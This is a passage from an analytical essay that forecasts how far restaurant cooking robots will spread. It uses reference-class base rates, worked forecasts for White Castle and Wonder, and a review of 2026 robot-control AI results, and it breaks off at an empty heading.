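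In a less showy example, Beijing Municipal Government (2026) reports that noodle robots in a university dining hall make four bowls in four minutes while other machines wash, chop and stir-fry. One chef and two operators can prepare lunch for 500 people in just over an hour. The hall has a predictable crowd and a fixed lunchtime, and it doesn't need to advertise the robots.

### Which conditions separate them

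The table sets these machines beside Flippy and the Infinite Kitchen.

| Machine | Work at each site | What people still do | Change to the layout | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chef Robotics' arms | About 10,000 servings a day | Cook and prepare the food | Works on the factory's own line | Rent by the shift or meal |
| Chipotle's package | Most of the restaurant's meat and rice | Load, cut, assemble, serve | New appliances in the existing kitchen | Not established |
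| Serving robots | Not established | Take orders, look after diners | Little, if the floor is flat | Not established |
| Wok robots | 260 to 350 dishes a day per machine at busy sites | Cut, load, plate | Replaces stoves | $4,400 to $14,800 |
| Beijing noodle shop | About 130 diners on the first day | Prepare sauces, load, clear tables, pour drinks | Restaurant built around the machines | Not established |
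| Flippy | About 250 baskets a day | Load the bins, serve the food | 9.5 feet of wall | About $60,000 a year |
| Infinite Kitchen | About $2.8 million of sales a year at the first site | Prepare, cook, garnish | Mostly new restaurants | $450,000 to $500,000 |

The lower figure for wok robots comes from Yicai Global's *Robot Chefs Boost Efficiency, Profitability at Chinese Restaurant*, which describes a restaurant in Ningbo where five machines cooked over 1,300 dishes a day without any chefs during a holiday.

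**Price** relative to the wages saved distinguishes the wok robots from Flippy better than anything else in the table. In the break-even formula, a low F makes up for almost every other weakness, so a wok robot that works only at lunch, or saves only part of a chef's time, can still pay for itself.

Volume explains why Chef's arms do well in factories, but it doesn't explain why wok robots spread further in restaurants than Flippy did. Flippy cooks nearly as many baskets a day as a wok robot cooks dishes at a busy site, and the typical wok robot is probably less busy than the ones reporters visit. The two machines do similar amounts of work, but the wok robot costs far less.

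Machines spread more easily when they fit existing kitchens, but fit alone is not enough. Chipotle could put its new grills into about 1,000 working kitchens, whereas Sweetgreen puts the Infinite Kitchen mostly into new ones. Basil Street's pizza vending machines and Chowbotics' salad machine needed no kitchen changes, yet both companies closed. Difficult installation will slow the spread of a machine even if it pays, but a machine that is simple to install can also be simple to remove.

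High **task coverage** seems to help much less than makers expect. Pazzi automated nearly all of the pizza-making but reached only two restaurants, while Chipotle's slicer only cuts vegetables and is in every restaurant the chain has. Low coverage doesn't guarantee wide use either, as happened with Picnic's topping machine. Judging by Chef's arms, a better measure may be the share of one particular worker's day that the machine takes over.

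The evidence on **repairs** is too thin to show whether they help explain why some machines spread and others didn't. Chef and Miso both maintain their own machines, Miso under its rental contracts. Chef may have an advantage because its robots are in about 20 large buildings, so a technician can service several in one visit. Guo Tao, an investor, told The Star that the cost of buying and maintaining wok robots puts off many small restaurants, which suggests that repairs matter even for cheap machines.

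### Cases that break the pattern

Chef Robotics has spread only when measured by servings. Its robots work in fewer buildings than the Infinite Kitchen, which is in 35 restaurants and counts as a partial deployment. A forecaster who uses Chef as a success story for restaurant robots is comparing a few very large sites with a goal of 1,000 small ones.

Even at a low price, wok robots don't spread everywhere, because they need a menu full of stir-fries and most American chains don't have one. In the United States, Bear Robotics (2026) was still demonstrating a stir-fry robot at a trade show in May. Shin Starr, whose robots cook Korean barbecue in food trucks, was looking to airports for its next sites (Slawsky, 2026, *Tord Olav Dønnum on the future of autonomous foodservice*). The maker of another Chinese model told China Daily (2026, *Cooking robots recreate dishes of master chefs as AI perfects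 recipes*) that it sells in more than 20 countries and regions, with particularly strong demand where there are large Chinese communities.

The most awkward case is Xiaocaiyuan, a Chinese chain of mid-priced restaurants. Before it listed its shares in December 2024, it planned to buy 3,000 wok robots at 50,000 yuan each, or about five for each restaurant it had in 2025. Terry (2026) reports that by August 2026 it had installed 300 across 824 restaurants. Ma and Lu report that the chain has robots in its 660 restaurants, which can't be true if it has installed only 300.

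Xiaocaiyuan had a cheap machine, a suitable menu, a central recipe system and enough money for the robots it planned. Its half-year results, *截至2026年6月30日止六個月業績公告* (2026), list about 1.5 billion yuan of financial investments, ten times the cost of those robots. The company had also set aside HK$103 million from its stock market listing for smart equipment and digital systems, and about half was still unspent. It spent HK$6.3 million of that money in the first half of 2026, enough for about 110 robots if it bought nothing else.

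The robots haven't visibly reduced the payroll either. Xiaocaiyuan's staff grew from 13,540 to 15,909 in six months, while it opened only 17 restaurants, and staff costs rose from 24.6% of revenue to 28.5% over a year. The company says it needed more people to serve more diners, raised pay and cut menu prices. Those reasons are believable, but if the machines saved as much labour as their makers claim, the chain should have been quicker to install them.

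Xiaocaiyuan has spent about a billion yuan on a central food factory that began production in 2026 and can supply 3,000 restaurants. Terry reports that robots there cut all the chain's braised pork into chunks, and that a line making chicken fillings runs with almost no workers. Like Chef Robotics, the chain may have found that robots are easier to keep busy in one large building than in hundreds of small ones.

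## Turning the record into a forecast

A forecaster turns the record of earlier machines into a probability by writing a precise question, collecting similar past cases, counting how many succeeded, and then adjusting for how the new machine differs.

### Writing a question that can be settled

A forecasting question needs a machine, a place, a count and a date. "Will White Castle automate 100 sites?" does not name the machine. In November 2026, more than 100 automated White Castle units were operating in Murphy USA's fuel and convenience stores under a programme run by that chain, according to QSR Web's *Murphy expands White Castle program to more than 100 units* (2026). The article does not mention Flippy, so a forecaster who had meant Flippy in White Castle's own restaurants could dispute whether those units counted.

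White Castle's plan to install Flippy had no deadline, so there was no date by which it could be judged to have failed. Miso Robotics (2022) announced that the robot would go into 100 standalone restaurants, to be scheduled "in the months and years ahead". Robotics 24/7's *Miso Robotics to Install Flippy 2 Frying Robot* gave the timing as "the next few years".

The count must also include only machines in service. About a year after the announcement, Fox Business' *White Castle hiring robots to ‘give the right tools’* reported that guests could see Flippy in action at 100 White Castle locations. At the end of 2022, Miso had a total of ten machines across all its customers.

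A usable version is: "On 31 December 2025, will at least 100 White Castle restaurants in the United States be using a Miso frying robot to cook customers' orders, according to Miso's filings?" The question also needs a simple rule for missing figures, such as using the last published count, because failing ventures often stop publishing them.

### Reference-class forecasting

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to forecast from. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky set out a method for forecasting from base rates in 1979. They argued that people predict from the details of the case at hand and neglect how similar cases turned out, which is perhaps the largest source of error in forecasting.

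*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), by the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg, retells an example from Kahneman's own experience. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Everyone on the team guessed that the work would take 18 to 30 months, but it took eight years. After they guessed, Kahneman asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. About 40% had given up, and none of the others had finished in under seven years. The expert already knew this when the team made its guesses, but had guessed in the same range as everyone else.

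*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) divides the method into five steps. The forecaster chooses a reference class, finds how its outcomes were distributed, makes an intuitive estimate for the new case, judges how well such estimates have predicted outcomes before, and moves the estimate towards the class average. In symbols:

Corrected estimate = A + r × (E − A)

A is the class average, E is the intuitive estimate, and r runs from 0, when intuitive estimates have been useless, to 1, when they have been perfect. If r is 0, the forecaster uses the class average.

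The British government uses the method for transport projects. According to *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), government guidance tells planners to raise cost estimates by percentages derived from reference classes of past projects. Flyvbjerg wrote or co-wrote much of this literature, so the claims for the method come largely from its advocates. Transport planners also have many finished projects to draw on, whereas anyone forecasting kitchen robots has about a dozen ventures, some with no published count.

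### Where to draw the edges

A forecaster should choose which machines belong in the reference class using facts available on the day of the demonstration. Leaving out a machine because it succeeded, or because its failure seemed to have a special explanation, would bias the forecast.

The class used here contains American and European ventures that had publicly shown a robot or other new automated machine for cooking or assembling food, or making drinks, by the end of 2021. This cutoff gives every venture at least five years to spread. It excludes Kernel, Chipotle's two trials, ABB's BurgerBots and probably Stellar Pizza, which are too recent to count as failures or successes. Each company appears once, so Chippy has no row separate from Flippy's. Spyce also has one row, because its founders have stayed with the technology through both sales.

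The class excludes ordinary appliances because restaurants already knew how to buy, use and repair them. It excludes serving robots because they don't prepare food. Chinese wok robots are the hardest to justify excluding, since they do cook. But they cost a small fraction of what most machines in the class cost and suit menus that few American chains have, and a buyer could see both facts from the start.

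These choices affect the forecast more than any later arithmetic. No venture in the table below has passed 1,000 machines, but including the serving-robot makers Pudu, Keenon and Bear Robotics would add three that have.

### Eleven ventures

The dates are for the first public showing or opening, or for the earliest year on record where that is unclear.

| Venture | First shown | Most sites or machines in service | Outcome | Years between |
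|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | 2012 | 1 | Closed in 2023 | 11 |
| Zume (pizza only) | 2016 | 1 kitchen | Left pizza in 2020 | 4 |
| Flippy | 2017 | 17 | Still running | 9 so far |
| Cafe X | 2017 | At least 5 | Closed its downtown sites in 2020 | 3 |
| Chowbotics | 2017 | Not established | Closed in 2022 | 5 |
| Infinite Kitchen, from Spyce | 2018 | About 36 | Still growing | 8 so far |
| Picnic | 2019 | Not established | Insolvent in 2026 | 7 |
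| Pazzi | 2019 | 2 | Liquidated in 2022 | 3 |
| Basil Street | By 2021 | About 12 | Sold off in 2022 | At least 1 |
| Piestro | By 2021 | None by October 2021 | Closed by June 2026 | About 5 |
| Karakuri | By 2021 | 1 known | Closed in 2023 | At least 2 |

Flippy, the Infinite Kitchen and Basil Street each passed 10 machines. Chowbotics and Picnic probably did too, since both sold to a range of outside customers. No venture has a published count above 100, though Chowbotics or Picnic might have passed that number. None reached 1,000. A company the size of Picnic, which had 20 to 100 employees in its last years, could hardly have looked after 1,000 machines without anyone noticing.

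### Estimating a rate when nobody has succeeded

If each venture had a 5% chance of success, all eleven would still fail 57% of the time (0.95¹¹), so a record of no successes doesn't mean the chance is zero.

The simplest correction is Laplace's rule of succession:

Estimated rate = (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Here s is the number of successes and n is the number of cases. The formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. It gives the exact average if the forecaster thought every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely before seeing any cases. That assumption is generous to new restaurant hardware, since few people would think a 90% success rate as likely as a 5% one. A common alternative adds half a success and half a failure, which gives (s + 0.5) ÷ (n + 1).

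| Threshold | Ventures that passed it | Adding one of each | Adding half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 sites | 3 to 5 of 11 | 31% to 46% | 29% to 46% |
| 100 sites | 0 to 2 of 11 | 8% to 23% | 4% to 21% |
| 1,000 sites | 0 of 11 | 8% | 4% |

If the true success rate is q, the chance of no successes in n cases is (1 − q)ⁿ. For eleven cases, that chance is 5% when q is 24%. (For larger classes, 3 ÷ n is a good approximation of this value of q.) The record is therefore compatible with almost any rate below one in four, and a forecaster who says 2% is relying on something besides these eleven ventures.

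Flippy and the Infinite Kitchen are still running, so it is too early to count them as failures. Counting years instead of ventures avoids this problem. The eleven ventures add up to about 58 years, and none has reached 1,000 sites. Assuming half a success in that time gives a rate of 0.9% a year, and assuming one gives 1.7%. Over five years, that makes 4% to 8%, the same as before, because the ventures lasted about five years on average. The calculation assumes that a venture is as likely to succeed in its first year as in its ninth, which probably understates the chances of a machine that is already in 36 kitchens.

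### What the table leaves out

DigitalFoodLab wrote its 2022 article after a run of closures and looked for what the closed companies had in common. A list of failures doesn't show how many companies tried, so a forecaster can take explanations from it but not a failure rate. The details also need checking, since the article valued Zume at around $4 billion, far above the highest figure in other coverage.

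Successes that get little press are harder to find. Murphy's programme passed 100 units with much less coverage than Creator got for one restaurant. It might not qualify for the class, because the units are in fuel stations and Murphy still calls the programme a test. Murphy has also published no sales or profit figures for the units. If it did qualify, the count at 100 sites would go from none in eleven to one in twelve, and the first formula would give 14% instead of 8%. Companies that sell equipment to the trade and don't seek press coverage could be missing for the same reason.

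Some ventures closed before showing a machine in public, or showed one only to investors. Including them would lower the deployment rate for machines in general, but not for machines that have already had a public demonstration.

A better table would start from a list that somebody made without knowing the outcomes. Miso Robotics' offering circular of January 2026 contains one, naming Nala Robotics, Hyphen, Lab2Fab, Picnic and Middleby as competitors. Picnic was insolvent four months later. Only one of the five is in the table above, which shows how much a reference class built from news coverage can miss. Listing the exhibitors at next year's restaurant equipment show and looking them up five years later would give a better base rate than this table does.

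### White Castle's 100 Flippys

By February 2022 White Castle had tried the robot for over a year and decided to buy more, so the plan deserved better odds than a new demonstration. The closest comparison is with earlier announcements of large installations. The deadlines for three of those had passed by then, and the others in this table had later deadlines or none.

| Plan | Number planned | Due | Result |
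|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum Machines | 1,500 restaurants | 2017 | None open |
| Flippy at CaliBurger | Most of its American restaurants | End of 2019 | Missed |
| Basil Street | Up to 100 machines | End of 2021 | About 12 |
| Flippy at White Castle | 100 restaurants | No date given | At most 13 by the end of 2025 |
| Flippy at Wing Zone | 20 restaurants | No date given | Below 20 at every published count |
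| Piestro at 800 Degrees | 3,600 machines | August 2026 | Piestro had closed |

With no successes in three cases, the rule of succession gives a 20% chance. White Castle owned all its restaurants, so nobody had to persuade licensees, which is a reason to forecast higher. But Miso had only four machines with customers at the end of 2021, and the plan was for 100 at one chain. These two points roughly cancel, so the forecast stays at 20%.

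The answer was no. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. Here, a forecast of 20% scores 0.04, a forecast of 50% scores 0.25, and a reader who believed the announcement and forecast 90% scores 0.81.

The correction formula can be applied to White Castle's estimate of 100 robots. Momentum Machines had delivered none of its planned robots and Basil Street 12%, an average of 6%, which would mean 6 robots for White Castle. Earlier plans had been poor guides, so r should be small, say 0.2. The forecast is then 6 + 0.2 × 94, or about 25 robots. The real figure was at most 13, so even this heavily corrected forecast was too high, though much closer than 100.

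One good score is weak evidence, especially when the reference class was chosen after the result was known. The plans in the last two rows of the table are a slightly fairer check because their outcomes were still unknown in February 2022. Both failed, as expected from the low base rate. All six plans have now failed, which lowers the estimated chance that the next one succeeds to 12.5%.

The same counts fill in the three-step formula for a newly demonstrated machine:

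- Ten of the eleven ventures got a machine into a working site, which the rule of succession turns into 85%.
- At most two of Miso's five pilots led to a plan for a large rollout, at White Castle and CaliBurger, which gives 43%.
- None of the six plans succeeded, which gives 12.5%.

Multiplying them gives between 4% and 5%. Miso's pilots may not be typical, but the result is close to the 4% to 8% from the table of ventures. The calculation also shows that the odds drop sharply between the first restaurant, which has been fairly easy to get into, and the hundredth.

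### Wonder's 50 to 100 machines

When Wonder bought Spyce in November 2025, Restaurant Business reported that the company planned to test Spyce's machine in New York in 2026 and install 50 to 100 of them in 2027. The outcome is not yet known, so a forecaster can ask, "Will Wonder have the Infinite Makeline, or a later version of the same bowl machine, making customers' orders in at least 50 of its own kitchens on 31 December 2027?" The Infinite Makeline is Wonder's new name for its version of the machine. The question counts only Wonder's own kitchens because the company also hopes to sell the machine to universities and hospitals.

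The forecast starts at 12.5%, the figure from the six announced plans. It is easier to adjust as odds, the chance of yes divided by the chance of no. A 12.5% chance is odds of 1 to 7. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a factor, above 1 if it favours yes and below 1 if it favours no.

| Evidence | Factor | Running probability |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: none of six plans met | | 12.5% |
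| Wonder owns both the maker and the kitchens | × 3 | 30% |
| It has money, and its store openings are near plan | × 1.5 | 39% |
| It now speaks of "tens of locations" | × 0.5 | 24% |
| Its own target for new kitchens barely reaches 50 | × 0.5 | 14% |

**Ownership** gets the largest factor because it removes the need to persuade an outside chain to order, a step that stopped several earlier plans. Sweetgreen was in the same position when it owned Spyce and went from 10 machines to 30 in about 13 months, more than any of the six failed plans produced.

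Wonder can also afford the machines. At about $500,000 each, 50 to 100 of them would cost $25 million to $50 million, and Fortune (2026) reported a $650 million funding round. Wonder also has a good record of opening stores. Restaurant Business expected it to finish 2025 with 92 locations, and Wonder (2026) was aiming for more than 200 by the end of 2026. *Wonder plans Texas expansion, launches $10-a-month platform ahead of potential IPO* (Sunil, 2026) reported 170 by late October. At that pace it will end the year with 185 to 195, or roughly nine-tenths of the increase it planned. The factor is still only 1.5 because Wonder has opened many stores but installed this machine only once.

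By the machine's debut in September 2026, Fast Casual was reporting only "tens of locations" for 2027. This change of wording is evidence against the plan. The phrase could mean 90, but a company that still expected 50 to 100 would have had little reason to drop the numbers at the debut.

The last row comes from Wonder's figures. Its spokesperson told Food On Demand that the company aimed to put the technology in half of its new kitchens from 2027. If Wonder opens 100 to 120 kitchens that year, half is 50 to 60, which would only just clear the threshold even if installations started in January and had no delays. Some kitchens due in the first months of 2027 have probably already been designed without the machine. If installations don't begin in earnest until July, the total falls to 25 or 30. Reaching 100 would take about 200 openings or many refits of older kitchens.

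The result is 14%, close to the starting estimate, though that is partly luck. A forecaster who stopped after the favourable evidence would have said 39%, so it's worth looking for contrary evidence before settling on a number. The factors are also judgements, and using 2 instead of 3 for ownership gives 10%, while using 5 gives 21%.

I left out one weak sign of a delay. In June, Marc Lore told Gerut that the machine would reach its first Wonder kitchen the following month, but Wonder didn't announce the debut until mid-September. The machine may have been running unannounced for weeks by then, so there may have been little or no delay.

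A reasonable central forecast is 25 machines, with an 80% range of about 5 to 60. Together with the 40 or so that Sweetgreen should have by then, that makes about 65, still short of 100. Wonder is also preparing to go public, and its filings would probably give a machine count. If Wonder has fewer than 10 machines at the end of June 2027, the chance that it reaches 50 by December is perhaps 3%, but if it has 25, the chance is better than even.

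### Two older kinds of forecast

The best-known forecast for cooks' jobs is from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether computers could do each of 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model on those judgments and used it to estimate, from job characteristics, the probability that computers could do each of 702 occupations. The estimates were 96% for restaurant cooks, 94% for short-order cooks and 81% for fast-food cooks.

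The number of cooks has grown since 2013. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly half a million fast-food cooks that year, and O*NET's figure for 2024 is 669,500. The number of restaurant cooks rose from about 1 million to about 1.4 million over the decade to 2023.

This doesn't quite refute Frey and Osborne. They estimated whether automation was technically possible and suggested it might come over "perhaps a decade or two", which gives them until 2033. Employment is also an imperfect test, because machines can take over part of a job while the number of restaurants grows. But the press often reported the probabilities as the chance that a job would disappear, and read that way, they have been poor forecasts so far. The order also looks wrong, because fast-food cooks got the lowest figure of the three, even though robot makers went after their work first because it is so repetitive.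 In terms of the three-step formula, a probability like 96% helps predict whether a demonstration will succeed, but is little help in predicting what happens after it.

Market-size projections have a different fault: readers can rarely tell what they include. Rogelberg cites an expected $28 billion for the global restaurant automation market in 2026. At Flippy's price of $60,000 a year, that would rent about 467,000 Flippys. The two machines in the table that are still running total about 50 units, so nearly all of the $28 billion must be for other products, presumably ones such as ordering screens and software.

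In its filing, Miso estimates its opportunity from frying at $4 billion. If that means yearly revenue, it is about 7,800 times what Miso took in during 2025, and earning it would take about 67,000 Flippys at the same price. The figure is a ceiling because it assumes that a very large number of restaurants adopt the robot. It has no date or probability, so a forecaster can leave it out.

Even an accurate projection of robot prices can fail to predict deployment. Rogelberg also reports that the investment firm ARK expected in 2019 that industrial robots would get 50% to 60% cheaper by 2025. By Rich Hull's account, the price of Flippy's arm dropped by even more, but the number of Flippys in service fell anyway, because the arm was only a small part of what each machine cost to run.

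### When to abandon the base rate

*Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) warns that adjusting the base rate can reintroduce the original optimism, and recommends adjusting only when there is strong evidence that the project differs from past ones. A more polished demonstration, a famous investor or a large funding round shouldn't count as such evidence, because Zume had all three and still fell short.

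The right response to strong evidence is often to change the reference class. A forecaster who had classed Chipotle's two-sided grill as a kitchen robot in 2024 would have given it perhaps a 10% chance of passing 1,000 restaurants, yet two years later the equipment package that includes it was in well over 1,000. The grill belonged with the ordinary appliances that a chain's head office buys for all its restaurants, which spread quickly once they pass their tests.

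Price can move a machine from one class to another. In a low-wage restaurant with average demand, a frying robot saves about $13,000 of labour a year after subtracting the work it adds. Flippy's fee is more than four times that amount. A frying robot that rented for less than $13,000 a year would pay for itself there, and would naturally be compared with the cheap wok robots.

As a machine's own record gets longer, it should also replace the class average. The sign to look for is a much larger second order from a customer that has no stake in the maker and has used the machine for a year. After that, the customer's installation rate is a better guide than the records of eleven ventures that never got that far. White Castle has met the conditions on ownership and length of use since 2021, but it has not placed such an order.

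*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* concedes that a forecast from past cases may miss an outcome without precedent. If one machine could do every job in an existing kitchen for about the price of a wok robot, the table above would be almost no use in forecasting its deployment. But several of the eleven ventures looked unprecedented when they started, so a forecaster needs evidence from a working kitchen before setting the table aside.

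## Deciding how far better AI should change the forecast

The eleven ventures behind the base rate had all shown their machines by the end of 2021, and robots have become much more capable since then. Someone impressed by a new demonstration could therefore argue as follows:

1. Kitchen robots failed because they could not see and handle food well enough.
2. Robots can now learn to do both.
3. So a new machine is too different from the old ones for their record to be a useful guide.

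The conclusion doesn't follow if other problems would have stopped the old ventures anyway. But the argument could be partly right, and in that case the forecast should still change. The newest evidence is about the second step.

### How robots learn a task

Engineers chose nearly every movement of the earlier machines in advance. The paddles in Creator's toaster moved the same way for every bun, and whenever Zume's chefs changed the dough, the engineers had to adjust the robots. Flippy could recognise food with its cameras, but its arm still needed baskets of one shape and bins in fixed places.

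With learned control, engineers give the robot examples instead of writing out its movements. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer explains that a person steers the robot through a task by remote control hundreds of times, and engineers train a model on the recordings so that the robot can do the task itself. He had expected spreading peanut butter to require force sensors, but the company Physical Intelligence did it with cameras alone by collecting more recordings. In a kitchen, a new ingredient could then require a few hundred more examples instead of a new dispenser.

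A vision-language-action model (VLA) applies the same idea to many tasks. It takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs the robot's movements.

Engineers can also control a robot with a general language model, the kind behind chatbots. The model looks at camera images and writes code or sends commands. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes an OpenAI employee who connected the company's GPT-6 Astra model to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes. After five rounds, the robot had painted a good likeness of the Golden Gate Bridge.

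*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared old and new methods on a two-armed robot. In a test of choosing the right object, Astra succeeded 90% of the time when it worked directly from the camera images, compared with 30% for conventional code written for the task. When Astra could only pick from a menu of ready-made movements, it succeeded 25% of the time on an easier test, so much of the gain probably comes from adjusting each movement to what the cameras show.

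How much a model can do with a robot depends heavily on how the two are connected. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that earlier models mostly failed when they drove a robot's joints directly but could complete real tasks by supervising a controller that engineers had already trained. Delay is another problem. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, points out that the robot has to wait while the model thinks and the command travels over the internet. The essay suggests that engineers will probably overcome this. For now, the delay makes this setup a poor fit for a fryer, where the food keeps cooking while the robot waits.

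### Robot results in the autumn of 2026

The result closest to commercial use comes from car factories. Google DeepMind released its VLA Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), humanoid robots made by the American company Apptronik used it on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into the right containers with a 96% success rate.

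The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google did not disclose the number of attempts, the time each one took or the pace of the line. Performance usually drops when a demonstration robot leaves the laboratory, but Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said that the model improved markedly after a few weeks of extra training and lost little when it moved to the real line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). If that holds up elsewhere, it would be a real change from Creator, which needed six years to get from its demo day to its first public lunch.

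For a kitchen, 96% is still low, because a fry station that cooks 250 baskets a day would need ten interventions a day. Chicken tenders are also less rigid and less uniform than metal brackets.

Mercedes has also been slow to move beyond trials. In March 2025, Autocar's *Mercedes-Benz begins using AI robotics to make its cars* reported that the company planned to roll out humanoid robots across its American and European lines. Twenty months later, the work was still a proof of concept.

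Google DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 tasks in the laboratory, including serving food with tongs. It reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than before. These are relative gains, so a rise from 40% to 80% counts as 100%. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives some of the actual rates:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
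| Take a mug off its hook and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |

Google DeepMind's product page *Gemini Robotics 2.5* advertises "human-level dexterity", but a restaurant would be unlikely to keep a worker who dropped one mug in four. The previous version did worse on some closing-time jobs in July, when Google DeepMind tested it on a humanoid with five-fingered hands. It tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

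Language models have improved even faster than VLAs. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave each model control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each of ten tasks, the model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. This design guards against the common demonstration trick of testing a robot only where its builders tuned it.

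The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. It was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, which would be more useful to a restaurant, all the models together got only five dishes into the rack. None of them got any laundry into a washing machine.

Results on real robots are improving quickly as well. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks using two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each task. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

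Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many such tests into one index. Playground, which evaluates robot models, compares each new top model with π0, the best model of October 2024, by the odds of outscoring it on the same test. Those odds doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September 2026. Playground has also followed five tests since January 2025. In August 2026 the best system could do a quarter of their tasks reliably (at least four times in five), up from 17% a year earlier. By November the best system could do 43%.

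Speed and cost are much further behind. In one set of real-robot tests, the top language model finished one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each success took about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. Even if a person also took 30 minutes, the labour would cost $11.50 at $23 an hour.

Playground calculates that if the pace of improvement since September lasted another year, the system would finish nine in ten of these tasks, in about three minutes and for $12 each. Three minutes of a worker's time costs $1.15. The $12 estimate accounts for the model failing less often but not for cheaper computing. The expense-management firm Ramp found that the price companies paid for a given amount of AI output fell by 75% in the year to April 2025 (reported by Rogelberg). At that rate, $12 would become $3 after a year and 75 cents after two. Cost could therefore stop being an obstacle by the end of 2028,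 though this assumes that both steep trends continue.

None of these tests took place in a restaurant kitchen. The closest 2026 result is probably Chef Robotics' two-armed burger system, which still spoils about one burger in eleven. The second step of the argument therefore holds for seeing and simple gripping, and increasingly for harder handling, but not yet for the reliability a kitchen needs.

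### Which failures better control would have prevented

Better control would have removed a known fault from four of the eleven ventures.

| Venture | What better control could have fixed | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | Slicing tomatoes, years of tuning | About nine staff at lunch, and one restaurant to pay for it all |
| Zume | Adding toppings by hand | Sales equal to two ordinary pizzerias |
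| Flippy | Patties on the wrong tray, loading the bins | A fee that a one-person fry station in a low-wage state can't cover |
| Picnic | Carrying pizzas to the oven, slicing them | About two hours of work a day at an ordinary pizzeria |

The case that better AI would help is much weaker for the other companies. Pazzi's robots already did nearly every step, and Basil Street's machines only had to bake frozen pizzas. Cafe X's machines kept serving coffee at airports after the downtown sites closed, so they evidently worked. Sweetgreen kept buying the Infinite Kitchen, but its price and the difficulty of fitting it into older restaurants limit its deployment. For Chowbotics, Piestro and Karakuri, there is too little evidence to blame the machines' abilities.

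The first step of the argument is true of some ventures, but even those had another serious problem. Flippy is the most likely to have turned out differently with better AI, because fewer faults would have reduced both the restaurant's work and Miso's spending on support.

A good objection is that the table is unfair to learned control because it covers only the old machines with better software, when the companies might have built something different. Picnic's machine only added toppings because a machine that also carried, baked, sliced and boxed was too hard to build for an ordinary pizzeria. A general robot could do those other jobs, mop the floor, and move on to whatever needed doing next, which no machine in the record could do.

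Better AI could let one robot move between kitchen jobs, and this is the main reason to raise the forecast. But the robots in the 2026 tests are still some way from doing that. A forecaster should ask whether the robot on show moves between jobs or is another single-station machine with better software.

### Hardware gets cheaper more slowly than AI

Restaurants would also need arms, motors and technicians to benefit from better control. Ioana Marinescu and Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania made this argument in a working paper that Brookings published in November 2025. According to Rogelberg's summary, the cost of developing and building robots is falling more slowly than the cost of AI software. Marinescu told Rogelberg that people have been trying to automate physical work for centuries, and that she doubts the new technology will greatly increase productivity.

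Figures in the same article give a rough idea of how much faster the price of AI falls than the price of robots. The investment firm ARK's forecast for industrial robots works out at a fall of 11% to 14% a year, and Rich Hull's figure for Flippy's arm works out at about 28% a year. The price of AI fell by 75% in one year. Even if software were free, most of a restaurant's bill would remain. Miso's cost of revenue was about $100,000 per machine in 2025, several times the price of an arm.

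Hull argues that the robot arm is already cheap, but this helps less than it seems to, because the rest of the cost is people and parts. Ajay Agrawal suggests redesigning the restaurant, which pays off where wages are high.

Software can also make cheaper hardware good enough. Physical Intelligence's robots spread peanut butter without force sensors, and the arm that painted the bridge was cheap. Programmed robots need precise arms because they can't detect when they miss. A robot that watches its own hand can correct an imprecise movement, so a maker might use a cheaper arm. Nobody has shown that such an arm would survive years of hot oil and grease, and it would take a pilot to find out.

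The most convincing reply is that better software gets more work out of the same hardware. At $60,000 a year and 4.2 hours of useful work a day, a frying robot costs about $39 for each hour of work it replaces. If better software let the same machine do other jobs too, and so work ten useful hours a day, the cost would fall to about $16 an hour. That would be below a Californian wage and close to the cost of a $12 wage with payroll taxes and insurance. Marinescu and Kording's point about falling prices would still be true, but it would matter less.

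Politics could slow the fall in hardware prices. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that the United States has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots on security grounds, and that Chinese companies build many of the robots this software might run on. The humanoid that Artificial Analysis simulated is a Chinese model. If the rules also cover kitchen machines, they would shut out the cheap wok robots, which are the best evidence that a low price makes a cooking robot spread.

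### People who expected too little of AI

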